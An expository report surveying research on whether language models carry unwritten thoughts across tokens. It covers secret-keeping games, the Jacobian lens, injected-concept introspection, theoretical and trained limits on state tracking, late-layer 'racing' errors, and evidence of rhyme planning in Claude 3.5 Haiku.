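A model could pass the first of Huang's tests without holding a number in mind. Suppose people who choose a number from 1 to 10 choose 7 in 30% of cases, and the other nine share the remaining 70%. A model that has learned these frequencies but hasn't chosen a number could answer yes to "Is it 7?" 30% of the time, and to each other number as often as people choose it. Its rates would add up to one, as would those of a model that settled on 7 in every game. A total far from one therefore rules out that the answers came from a number held in mind, but a total of one doesn't confirm it.

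A more basic problem is that every conversation in that test began with the same words. Since the text determines the cache, any number the model held must have been the same in every conversation.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The user tells a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". The model's replies are sampled greedily until the user asks for the number, and that answer is sampled at random. Across repeated games, the answers may include any number from 1 to 10. But the games are identical until that last answer, so different answers cannot reflect different earlier choices.

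Shkolnikov calls the mistake of treating the later answer as a report of an earlier choice "deferred commitment". It affects more careful experiments too. Luo and colleagues had a model keep a secret concept during a guessing game, copied the conversation at various points and asked in each copy what the secret was. The answers drifted as the game went on, and the researchers interpreted this as a change in the model's belief. Shkolnikov objects that the question adds text, which puts the model in a new state. The drift may only mean that a longer conversation makes a different answer likely.

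In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), Baldelli and colleagues prove that an agent can't keep a secret fixed if its only memory is the conversation both sides can see and that conversation still leaves several possibilities open. To test this, they stop a game before the secret is revealed, copy the dialogue and ask about the possible secrets. An agent with a real secret should confirm it and reject the alternatives. Giving the agent a private place for notes can solve the problem. *Remembering a Number* reports that consistency in Hangman rose as high as 100% with private notes, though one model reached only 16 to 20% in a game that simulated medical diagnosis.

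Contradictions are also a poor measure of whether a host has a secret, because a host without one can still answer consistently. At each guess in Bulls and Cows, it could randomly pick a number that fits all its earlier answers and score the guess against that. In simulations with all 27,216 possible numbers, *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* found that players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against this host, the same as against an honest one. No player could tell from the results which host they were facing.

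A model struggles because it has to work out which numbers are left every time it answers. A simulated host that ignored the earlier answers had contradicted itself in 79% of games by the fifth turn. One that took them into account 95% of the time still did so in 12% of games. ChatGPT Voice therefore failed partly because it had no number and partly because it couldn't do the reasoning needed to hide this.

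Writing the number in hidden reasoning helps only if the product keeps that reasoning for the next turn. OpenAI's guidance describes conversations in which the software discards the reasoning after each turn, and Anthropic's guidance described the same for earlier Claude models. But OpenAI now gives developers ways to keep it, and newer Claude models keep it by default. It is not publicly known whether ChatGPT Voice keeps it. Where the reasoning is kept, the number is text that the user doesn't see, so a successful game wouldn't be evidence of an unwritten thought.

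All these tests require the model to keep a secret that nothing in the text determines, but most thoughts aren't like that. Anyone who reads a story about an animal that spins webs will have a spider in mind, even if the word never appears. The argument from the cache doesn't rule out a model doing the same. The best way to find out is to look at the model's vectors.

### Reading words the model hasn't said

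Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a tool called the Jacobian lens. It turns a vector from the middle of the network into a list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

To build it, the researchers took the residual stream at some layer and position and calculated how a tiny change there would affect the stream at the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over many positions in a thousand texts, which gives one matrix for each layer:

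$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream at the last layer and position $t'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ estimates what it would typically contribute to the final layer. The model's output matrix then converts this into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A vector might lead to a word in one text for many reasons, so the lens uses the average to pick out vectors that promote the word across many texts.

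An older tool, the logit lens, skips $J_\ell$ and applies the output matrix directly to the activations of middle layers. This works fairly well near the top of the network but gives mostly nonsense lower down, where the model represents things differently.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." The copied text did not mention fruit. They applied the lens partway through the word "crookedly", at the token "ook". Over a range of layers, the top word was "orange", and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. Other layers gave words such as "fruit" and "thinking". In the last few layers, these words gave way to "edly", the next token of the sentence.

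In another version, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same token, the lens showed "arithmetic" in the lower layers, then "nine", then "seven", and finally the next token as the layers went up.

The target word appeared in the lens in a substantial share of trials when the model was instructed to think of it, but almost never when there was no such instruction. It appeared more often in larger models. The wording of the instruction mattered a lot, and merely mentioning the word sometimes worked nearly as well as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model to ignore the word also made it appear occasionally, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

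The lens readings can't show whether the word "orange" persists between tokens, because the instruction is still in the text. Each new column can attend to the instruction again, so the model may be producing the word afresh each time. In the arithmetic example, "nine" and "seven" appear one after the other in the layers of a single column, as if the model were redoing the sum at that token. A thought also has to change later words to count as persistent, and the oranges had no visible effect on what the model wrote.

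The researchers tested for such effects by swapping one word for another inside the model. They prompted it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens showed the same word. They then replaced the part of the residual stream that pointed in the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount of "Rugby" and changed nothing else. The model then answered that it had been thinking of rugby. Across 14 categories, such as countries and animals, the swapped-in word was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

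The researchers made these changes at every position, including the one where the model chose its answer. So the swap shows that the answer depends on this part of the stream, but not that a sport chosen earlier was still there. The same limit applies to another of their examples, in which a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model normally answers 8, but it answers 6 when the researchers swap "spider" for "ant". This shows that the unspoken concept of a spider affected the answer, but not how long it had been there.

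Only a small part of the model's activity shows up in the lens. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 of the lens's words are active at once, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the residual stream. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far showed up at any one time, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, after the first few nearly the whole list showed up, including animals the model hadn't read yet. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens within a few words.

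A limit of six unrelated items seems similar to the limit of human working memory, but it has different consequences. A person who loses a word from working memory may not get it back, whereas a transformer can retrieve it by attending to the earlier position. The transformer therefore has less need to keep anything active.

The model also uses a lot of information that the lens doesn't detect. In one test, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" throughout the question that followed. When asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French. When asked for a well-known author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing good Spanish. The model must therefore also have held the language in another form, which it used to continue the text, the most ordinary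 task for a language model. The lens mostly finds content that a model can talk about or reason with, which is probably a small part of what the model carries from token to token.

### Changing what earlier tokens left behind

The German "Brot" example showed the need for an experiment that changes the stored vectors but not the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, reports such an experiment, using a different bread example.

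Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He filled in the model's answer himself with a random, unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models usually apologized and said it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the same words but added a vector for "bread" to the residual stream at positions before the forced answer. He got this vector by recording the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activity for other words. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted "bread" as its own choice and made up a reason why it had thought of the word. Adding the vector only after the forced answer, while the model was reading the question about it, did not have a similar effect, so activating the concept when the model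 replied was not enough to make it accept the word.

This is good evidence that the model's answer depends on what it computed before the forced word, and not only on the text. Lindsey calls that earlier state a prior intention, which may be too strong. The bread vector was spread over the earlier sentence, so it may simply have made the conversation seem related to bread, and "bread" seem like a natural reply. The model could usually still copy out the sentence correctly, so the vector hadn't replaced the words. Under either interpretation, an unwritten change at earlier positions altered a later answer.

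In a better-known experiment, Lindsey told models that he might inject a thought into their activity, and asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models claimed to notice anything. But the injection continued while the model was answering, so the model could have been responding to the ongoing injection rather than to anything stored.

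Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed that possibility. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. While the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose words were fixed in advance, they injected a vector for a concept such as "love" or "death". They then stopped the injection, but the altered keys and values stayed in the cache. Finally, they asked the model whether a concept had been injected and measured the probability that its next word would be "yes".

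With a plain question, the injection raised the probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also explained how a transformer can read its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The explanation helped more than any other text the researchers added to that question, but the model could also do well without it when they asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed especially prominent. Its accuracy on the vaguer question was 68% with no added text and 84% with meaningless filler, compared with 70% on the plain question with the explanation. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation made the answers worse.

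They also gave the model a list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. Picking correctly every time would provide $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. They recovered 1.66 bits with the prompt that worked best, reading the answers from a layer near the top of the network. These answers were right 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Much of this signal faded in the last few layers, so the model's actual replies contained less information about the concept than its middle layers did.

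Part of the effect may be that the injection confused the model and made it more inclined to say yes. Answers to obvious questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater, hardly changed. But on questions that often trip people up, such as whether snakes have eyelids, "yes" rose by up to 26 percentage points, and with some prompts it rose more on these questions than on the one about the injection. However, confusion doesn't explain how the model could pick "death" from a list.

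In a LessWrong post about the work, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues conclude that "Transformers are stateful within a conversation". The experiment shows that the model uses the cache when processing later tokens, and that the cache's contents can change its output. But the researchers injected this particular concept, and it would have disappeared if the software had deleted the cache and rebuilt it from the text. In normal use, the cache holds only what the model has computed from the text.

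A model can report little of a stored concept, according to Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). They repeated Lindsey's experiment on two much larger open models, with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected an injection in 54% of its coherent answers at the best layer, but it named the right concept in no more than 14% at any layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 32% and 13%.

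About three quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". If the model had roughly identified the concept, its wrong guesses should have been near misses, such as "lake" for "ocean". When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to answer, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but for injections in the middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones. They conclude that a model detects that something odd has happened without identifying what, and that the right word tends to come out because the continuing injection makes that word more likely.

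Even the detection result needs some caution, because an injection clearly makes Qwen say yes to strange questions. At one setting where it did well, it claimed in 29% of its answers to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It agreed more often that it had received an injected thought, so some of the detection is probably real.

Lederman and Mahowald accept that the cache in the Qwen 32B experiment retained information about the concept, but they object that this doesn't mean the model recognized it as one of its own states. Persistent thought doesn't require that recognition. A person can be in a bad mood all morning without noticing, and the mood will still affect what they say.

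Injections are artificial, and models never meet them in training, so they may not show how much content models normally pass between tokens. *Verbalizable Representations* identified the attention heads that do most to copy the lens's words from one position to another, and switched off the top 1% in the middle layers. On ordinary documents, 67% of the lens's top 25 words survived at the layers most affected, compared with 86% when the same number of random heads were switched off. In the experiment with injected thoughts, switching off the copying heads reduced the model's rate of reporting the concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not lower it. So these heads carry unspoken words forward, and the model needs them to answer questions about its earlier state. But switching them off changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared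 with 2% for random heads.

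## Whether a model can update what it holds without writing it down

A transformer can update information it hasn't written down, but when each update depends on the one before, its number of layers limits how many it can make. It can often still get the right answer by working out the combined effect of many updates instead of applying them one at a time. Small models learn to do this when trained on it. Large models often make mistakes after only a few updates, long before they could have run out of layers.

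### A state that climbs

In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer and colleagues argue from the rule that later token positions can use a result only in layers above the one that produced it.

Suppose there are five cups in a row with a ball under one of them, and a text describes a long series of swaps. A person watching the cups only has to remember where the ball is, and change that when its cup moves. Now suppose an 80-layer model does the same thing and needs two layers for each swap, one to fetch the ball's last position from the previous column and one to work out the new position. (To keep things simple, each swap has one column.)

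The column for the first swap has the ball's position by layer 2. The column for the second swap can't begin until layer 3 and finishes at layer 4. The fortieth swap takes up layers 79 and 80. The right answer is then at the top of the network, and the column for the forty-first swap has no layers left to use it.

The model can get around this by writing. If it writes "the ball is under cup 4", those words enter new columns at the first layer, and all 80 layers are available again. When a user lists a thousand swaps in one message, the model can't write between them, but it can go back through the list afterwards and write the position after each swap. Mozer and colleagues think talking to yourself is fine for hard problems like calculus, but that it is a bit weird to have to keep reminding yourself how two characters in a novel are related.

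Many things that look like updating don't need a chain of this kind. If a story says that Anna went to the kitchen, her earlier location no longer matters, and attention can find the latest sentence about her. A model can also track things separately. If Anna and Ben each take 20 numbered steps along a corridor, the model can follow two chains of 20 rather than one chain of 40.

### Combining the swaps

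Even with the cups, the model doesn't have to follow the ball. Suppose one swap exchanges the cups in places 1 and 3, and the next exchanges those in places 3 and 4. Together they move the cup in place 1 to place 4, the cup in place 3 to place 1, and the cup in place 4 to place 3. The model can work this out without knowing where the ball is or what happened earlier. It can therefore combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all in the same two layers.

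With 1,024 swaps, the first round leaves 512 combined moves, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. Ten rounds take 20 layers. The model then only has to look up where that move sends the ball from its starting place. So a network that could follow only 40 swaps one by one can handle 1,024 by combining them, and this leaves most of its layers unused.

This works because a combined move is no bigger than a single swap. However many swaps go into it, a move on five cups is a list of five destinations, and there are only 120 such lists. Other kinds of update don't stay small. Take a rule that says to square the current number and then add the next number in the text. If the next two numbers are $a$ and $b$, the combined rule turns $x$ into

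$$(x^2+a)^2+b = x^4+2ax^2+a^2+b$$

After ten numbers, the formula contains $x^{1024}$. A model that knows the starting number would do better to compute one step at a time, but the number of layers then limits how many steps it can take.

At the other extreme, the order of the updates makes no difference, as in adding up deposits in a bank account. Attention can take in all the deposits at once, so the model needs hardly any depth.

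*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks updates by difficulty, using examples from programming. The easiest is setting a variable once and never changing it. Overwriting a variable with a new value is harder, and computing its new value from its old one, as in "add 5 to x", is harder still. The hardest is setting one variable from another, as when two variables swap values.

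The difficulty also depends on the number of cups. The street version of the game usually has three, which is much easier because any series of moves on three cups comes down to two kinds of counting. A few layers can do that counting for a list of any length. Theorists like to study five cups because that is the smallest number with no known shortcut of this kind.

### What more layers or more writing can do

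William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved much of what we know about these limits. They showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup> if it answers without writing any intermediate steps. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if its components can count. Following five cups through a list of any length is outside this class, unless two classes that most computer scientists believe to be different turn out to be the same.

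So for any such transformer, there is probably some number of swaps it can't handle. The theorem doesn't give that number, and a sequence of that many swaps could be far longer than any text the model will ever see. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known results for transformers without chain of thought point to the same class.

In later work, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, asked what happens if the network gets deeper as the list gets longer. They showed that for a list of $n$ updates to a state with a fixed number of possible values, it is enough to have

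$$4\lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 5$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Their construction combines neighbouring updates in rounds, as in the cups example, but takes four layers per round and a few more to start and finish. A list of 1,024 updates needs 45 layers. By this formula, a 32-layer network can manage more than 50 updates and an 80-layer network more than 200,000. Making the network wider instead is hopeless, because the width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of $n$.

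Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) report in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the effect of written steps depends on how many there are. If the model can write about one step per update, it can follow the cups through a list of any length. If the number of steps can grow as some fixed power of the input's length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that also grows as some fixed power of that length.

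But if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, as the number of layers did above, the model still can't go beyond TC<sup>0</sup>. Ten extra layers can do more than ten extra tokens because a layer works on every column at once, while a token adds only one column.

These results concern what some setting of the weights could do. The proofs use hand-chosen weights and an idealized form of attention that selects only the best matches. Training has to find such weights by trial and error, and may fail.

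### What training finds

Transformers can be trained to solve the five-cup problem rather well. Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 moves, using a version with 60 possible arrangements. For each depth, they measured how many moves the best model could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that number took about 4.8 more layers, not much more than the four in their proof. According to their fitted line, 6 layers are enough for about 23 moves and 24 layers for about 310. Doubling the width of a 6-layer model let it follow only about seven more moves.

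He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ran a similar experiment, and their models followed more moves with fewer layers. Without writing out steps, the models kept track for about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. In both studies, the deeper models followed many more moves than they had layers, so they can't have been using a layer or two for each move.

He and colleagues also trained models to write down the arrangement after every move. These models made no mistakes on lists of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written arrangements with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the same as guessing.

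In some of their other results, trained models did less than the network could do. Models that wrote down only some of the arrangements had to combine several moves between written steps, and they never did better than chance, even though a four-layer model that wrote nothing could combine about 30 moves. On another problem with 60 possible states, a fixed number of layers is enough in theory for lists of any length, but the trained models got only a quarter of the answers right on lists of 128. They had learned the part of the problem that needs only counting and were guessing the rest.

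Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models on lists of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. They changed the first rearrangement in a list so that the final arrangement was different, and ran the model on the altered list. They then restored the vectors from the original list for the first few positions at a chosen layer, and checked whether the model gave the original answer again.

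If a model updates the arrangement one move at a time, the effect of the first move should travel one position to the right with each layer. If it combines moves into pairs, and then combines those pairs, the distance should double with each layer. Li and colleagues saw the second pattern. They also trained a simple program to read the current arrangement from the vectors, and the share of positions where this worked grew roughly exponentially with each layer.

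Some of the models also used a shortcut. Every rearrangement is equivalent to either an odd or an even number of swaps, and a model can determine which by counting. This rules out half of the possible answers, and the model works out the rest of the answer by combining moves. Two copies of the same model could learn different methods just because the training examples came in a different order. Models that used the shortcut generally did worse on longer lists. With either method, accuracy dropped steeply once the lists were much longer than those in training.

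Li and colleagues found no sign of one-by-one updating in any of their models. The person watching the cups has one belief about the ball and changes it. In these models, each column works out the arrangement from blocks of earlier moves, without starting from the previous column's answer. Later columns use the stored results for these blocks, so this is still persistent thought in one of its senses. But a model can keep track of a changing situation, in the sense of giving the right answer at every point, without having a single state that it revises. The models in this study were small and trained for this task, and nobody has shown that large ones follow the events of a novel in the same way.

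### Results that arrive too late

A model can also fail with most of its layers unused if it computes a result above the layers that need it. In one example from Mozer and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the story about Fred and his fishing pole and gave sensible advice on what to wear at a river bank. When it was then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, it said this was highly likely. The model sometimes answered correctly, and newer models make this mistake much less often.

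*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) studied this kind of error in Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. A typical prompt was "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank", with up to five irrelevant sentences around it. The model then had to say whether the bank was a geographical feature and, separately, whether it was a financial institution. Both answers had to be right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The model made almost no mistakes on the prompts alone, but its accuracy fell sharply when irrelevant sentences were added.

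The researchers explain this as a race between two processes. While the column for "bank" is still being updated to the river meaning by the mention of a fishing rod, the columns for the question are already reading from it. They do most of this reading in the middle layers, and the model's final answer is usually visible by about layer 20, roughly halfway up. If the "bank" column reaches the river meaning after that, the update comes too late to affect the answer.

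Lepori and colleagues tested when the model settled on a meaning for "bank" by copying the word's vector from various layers into another prompt, which asked the model to describe it. The irrelevant sentences delayed the river meaning by several layers.

They then took the vector from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier layer in the same column, so that the finished version was available when the model processed the question. Accuracy rose, and it rose by a similar amount when they held the vector fixed in the layers between, so the improvement came from having the result earlier rather than from extra processing. Adding random noise to the vector helped much less.

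The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the researchers tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted a success if any pair worked. The method also isn't a practical remedy, since someone has to know which word to fix. Still, it is direct evidence for the mechanism Mozer and colleagues describe. The model had worked out the right meaning, but in a layer too late for it to use that meaning when processing the question.

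An older study, *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), found the same problem in two-step questions. It asked models to complete sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from him to Yoko Ono. When a 40-layer version of Llama 2 answered correctly, the researchers could first read the equivalent of "John Lennon" from the column for the song at about layer 8 on average, and the equivalent of "Yoko Ono" from the last column at about layer 17.

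Biran and colleagues also collected questions that a model got wrong although it could answer each half separately. For up to 66% of these, moving a vector from a later layer to an earlier one produced the right answer, if they chose the best pair of layers. Their explanation is that a network looks up different facts in different layers. If the model reaches "John Lennon" only after the layers that store facts about his marriage, it can't go back to them. It would need either a second copy of the fact in a later layer or a written "John Lennon" to start from.

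### Keeping score without writing

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested 18 models, from smaller ones up to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on a task closer to everyday use. A prompt gives three people's scores and a list of changes, such as "Carol gives 2 points to Leo" and "Leo loses 3 points", then asks for one person's final score. The model must reply with only a number, within 16 tokens, so it can't write out the steps.

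The models were right 84.9% of the time with one change, 31.7% with three to seven changes, and 0.8% with a hundred. When the researchers gave them 512 tokens and told them to think step by step, accuracy on the lists of three to seven changes rose to 88.0%.

Part of this gap comes from the test itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 because all its replies ran into the 16-token limit, and it scored 60 out of 60 with a higher limit. GPT-5.2's replies did not run into the limit. It got 56 of the 60 short lists right but only 21 of 140 lists with between 10 and 100 changes, so the decline on long lists is real in at least that model.

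This task doesn't require a model to update a running state from layer to layer, because the order of the changes doesn't affect the final score, which is the starting score plus all gains minus all losses. In theory, a network needs very little depth to compute that, even with a hundred changes. The failures therefore reflect what training has taught these models to do in one pass, not the limit that Mozer and colleagues describe. Some of the difficulty also seems to come from finding the relevant lines, since the models were right only 52.4% of the time even when just one change on a short list affected the person in question.

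He and colleagues got a similar result with a harder task. They described an object with 60 possible orientations and a series of rotations, and asked open models with up to 32 billion parameters for the final orientation. With no written reasoning, every model scored close to chance after only four rotations, even though a network with dozens of layers has more than enough depth for four steps. The largest model was right only 62% of the time even with its full written reasoning, so looking up each rotation in the long description was evidently hard in itself.

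Order matters in the harder problems of *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. Leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well when updates only set or overwrote a value. When a variable changed by reference to itself or to another variable, the models got much worse as the lists grew longer, and they scored close to zero on the hardest problems. The theory predicts this order of difficulty, but the results don't establish that depth is the cause. Small transformers trained directly on these tasks in the same study failed to extend even the easiest kind of update to much longer lists.

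### Serial steps in a brain

A brain also has little time for each word. In 1982, Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, while a person can recognize a picture or understand a word in about half a second. That leaves time for no more than about a hundred steps in a row. Feldman and Ballard concluded that the brain must do a great deal in parallel at each step.

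The same calculation applies to speech. At two or three words a second, a speaker has about 330 to 500 milliseconds per word, which is enough for roughly 70 to 100 steps if each takes 5 milliseconds. The models that Biran and colleagues studied have between 32 and 80 layers. An English word takes about 1.3 tokens on average, so an 80-layer model goes through about 100 layers per word.

These figures are rough. If neurons need 10 milliseconds per step, the brain's total falls by half. Each transformer layer has two parts that run one after the other, and counting them separately would double the model's total. A layer and a round of neural firing also aren't the same amount of work. But the totals are close enough that the number of steps per word can't explain the difference between people and transformers.

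The difference appears over several words, because brain activity at the end of one word is still there at the start of the next. It can affect any area it connects to, including those that handle the earliest stages of processing. Over ten words, the brain can go through a chain of 700 to 1,000 steps, each able to build on the last. In an 80-layer transformer, the longest chain that doesn't pass through the written text is 80 layers, however long the text is. Some newer designs remove this limit by adding a direct route from the late layers back to the early ones.

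Feedback allows a long chain of updates but doesn't make the updates reliable. A person can follow the ball past the fortieth swap because each new position replaces the old one in the same brain. But if they lose the ball on 1% of swaps, their errors accumulate as in LeCun's formula, and after a hundred swaps they have probably lost it.

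## Whether a model settles what it will say before saying it

Language models sometimes settle on a word before they write the words that lead up to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, can have a rhyme ready before it starts the line, and some open models choose a noun before they write the "a" or "an" in front of it. Most plans that researchers have confirmed in open models extend only a word or a short phrase ahead. Models often contain information about words further ahead, but they don't always use it.

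### What would count as a plan

To find out whether a model had settled on "birthday" before it wrote "Happy", researchers look at its vectors, because the words alone can't show this. They often use a probe, a simple program trained to read one kind of information from the vectors. If a probe can predict a word several tokens ahead, the model may have planned that word, or the text may just be predictable. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict the later numbers, but the model doesn't need a plan to write them.

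Hanna and Ameisen therefore also require that changing the vectors change both the later word and the words before it, to suit the new ending. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" before any capital, so this isn't planning. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", "an" is right only because of the noun that follows. A model that reliably chooses the right article must already have some information about the noun.

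A representation of a later word counts as a plan only if it passes three tests. Researchers can read it before the model outputs the word, changing it changes the word, and changing it also affects the words in between. A word that appears in the Jacobian lens passes the first test, but the model may never output it.

### Why training could produce planning

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the prediction error. As janus argued, errors on later tokens also affect the computation at earlier ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out for a text of $n$ tokens:

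$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the error in the prediction made at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ is the weights as used at position $i$. The term improves position $i$'s own prediction when $i = j$, and makes position $i$ more useful to the later position $j$ when $j > i$.

Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which computation at earlier positions can help predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position because a later position will need it, even if it has no use at the current one. With breadcrumbs, the computation that best predicts the next token also happens to help with later ones. To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models, in which errors in predicting later tokens couldn't change what the model learned to compute at earlier positions. Any benefit these models got from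 earlier positions had to come from breadcrumbs.

The first experiment used a task designed to require pre-caching. The model reads a series of random numbers. At each step it usually has to repeat the current number, but sometimes it has to multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten and add up the sines of the results. Ten sines are a lot to compute at once, so it helps to compute each one when its number arrives and store it. Ordinary models learned to do this. When they needed the sum at 30% of steps, their error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. They did so even when they needed the sum at only 1% of steps, where about nine in ten of the stored sines were never used.

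On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, both ways. The average error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the ordinary model typically gave the correct next token about 13% more probability. A version that couldn't read earlier positions had an average error of 5.33. So without any pre-caching, the myopic model still got about 94% of the benefit of seeing the earlier text. In a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in the larger models.

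Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with an error of 2.53 for ordinary models and 3.29 for myopic ones. The gap may be larger partly because their myopic training also stopped later errors from adjusting the matrices that produce keys and values at earlier positions, which Wu and colleagues had allowed.

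Rofin and colleagues add another reason why a network might compute something that doesn't help predict the next token. The network uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at some positions may also run at others where it isn't needed. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, this effect and pre-caching together explained why the model keeps track of squares that don't affect which next moves are legal.

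They also examined Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to see which parts of its activity best predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. These were more often parts that help predict the next token than parts that mainly affect later predictions, as the breadcrumbs explanation implies. This is good evidence that a probe's success at reading later words usually doesn't come from planning. But the result is an average over ordinary text, so it could hide planning in the few places where a model has a strong reason to plan, such as a line that has to rhyme.

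### The rabbit poem

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a last word that both rhymed and made sense.

To find out, they used a second network that breaks the model's activity into millions of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as a word or a sound. They then traced which features contributed to the choice of "rabbit". Some of the most important were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for two rhyming words, "rabbit" and "habit". So the model had narrowed the ending to a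 few candidates but may not have chosen between them.

Next they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, and the model usually ended the line with "habit" instead. In another test they suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature from a different poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and the last word changed only when they did it at the line break.

The words in between changed as well. The "rabbit" features had helped produce the word "like" by activating features that come before comparisons. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. The model had therefore chosen some of its earlier words to fit the rhyme.

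Lindsey and colleagues then added either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Adding "rabbit" once produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the "rabbit" feature probably represents the animal as well as the word.

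The 70% figure measures how often the model can write towards a word that researchers give it, not how often it plans by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or their tool may have missed the plan.

This is still this report's clearest case of a persistent thought. The text contained neither rhyme when the line began, but vectors computed at the line break influenced the seventh word and some of the words before it.

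### Looking back instead of planning ahead

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same ability in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's vectors over many lines ending in one rhyme, such as "-ick", did the same for another, such as "-ain", and took the difference. Adding this difference at the last word of a new first line usually made the model end the second line in the other rhyme, about as often as it would have rhymed without the change.

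But a model could pass this test without planning. If it computes the rhyme only when it produces the last word, it can attend back to "brick", where the vector now resembles "pain", and output a word that rhymes with "pain".

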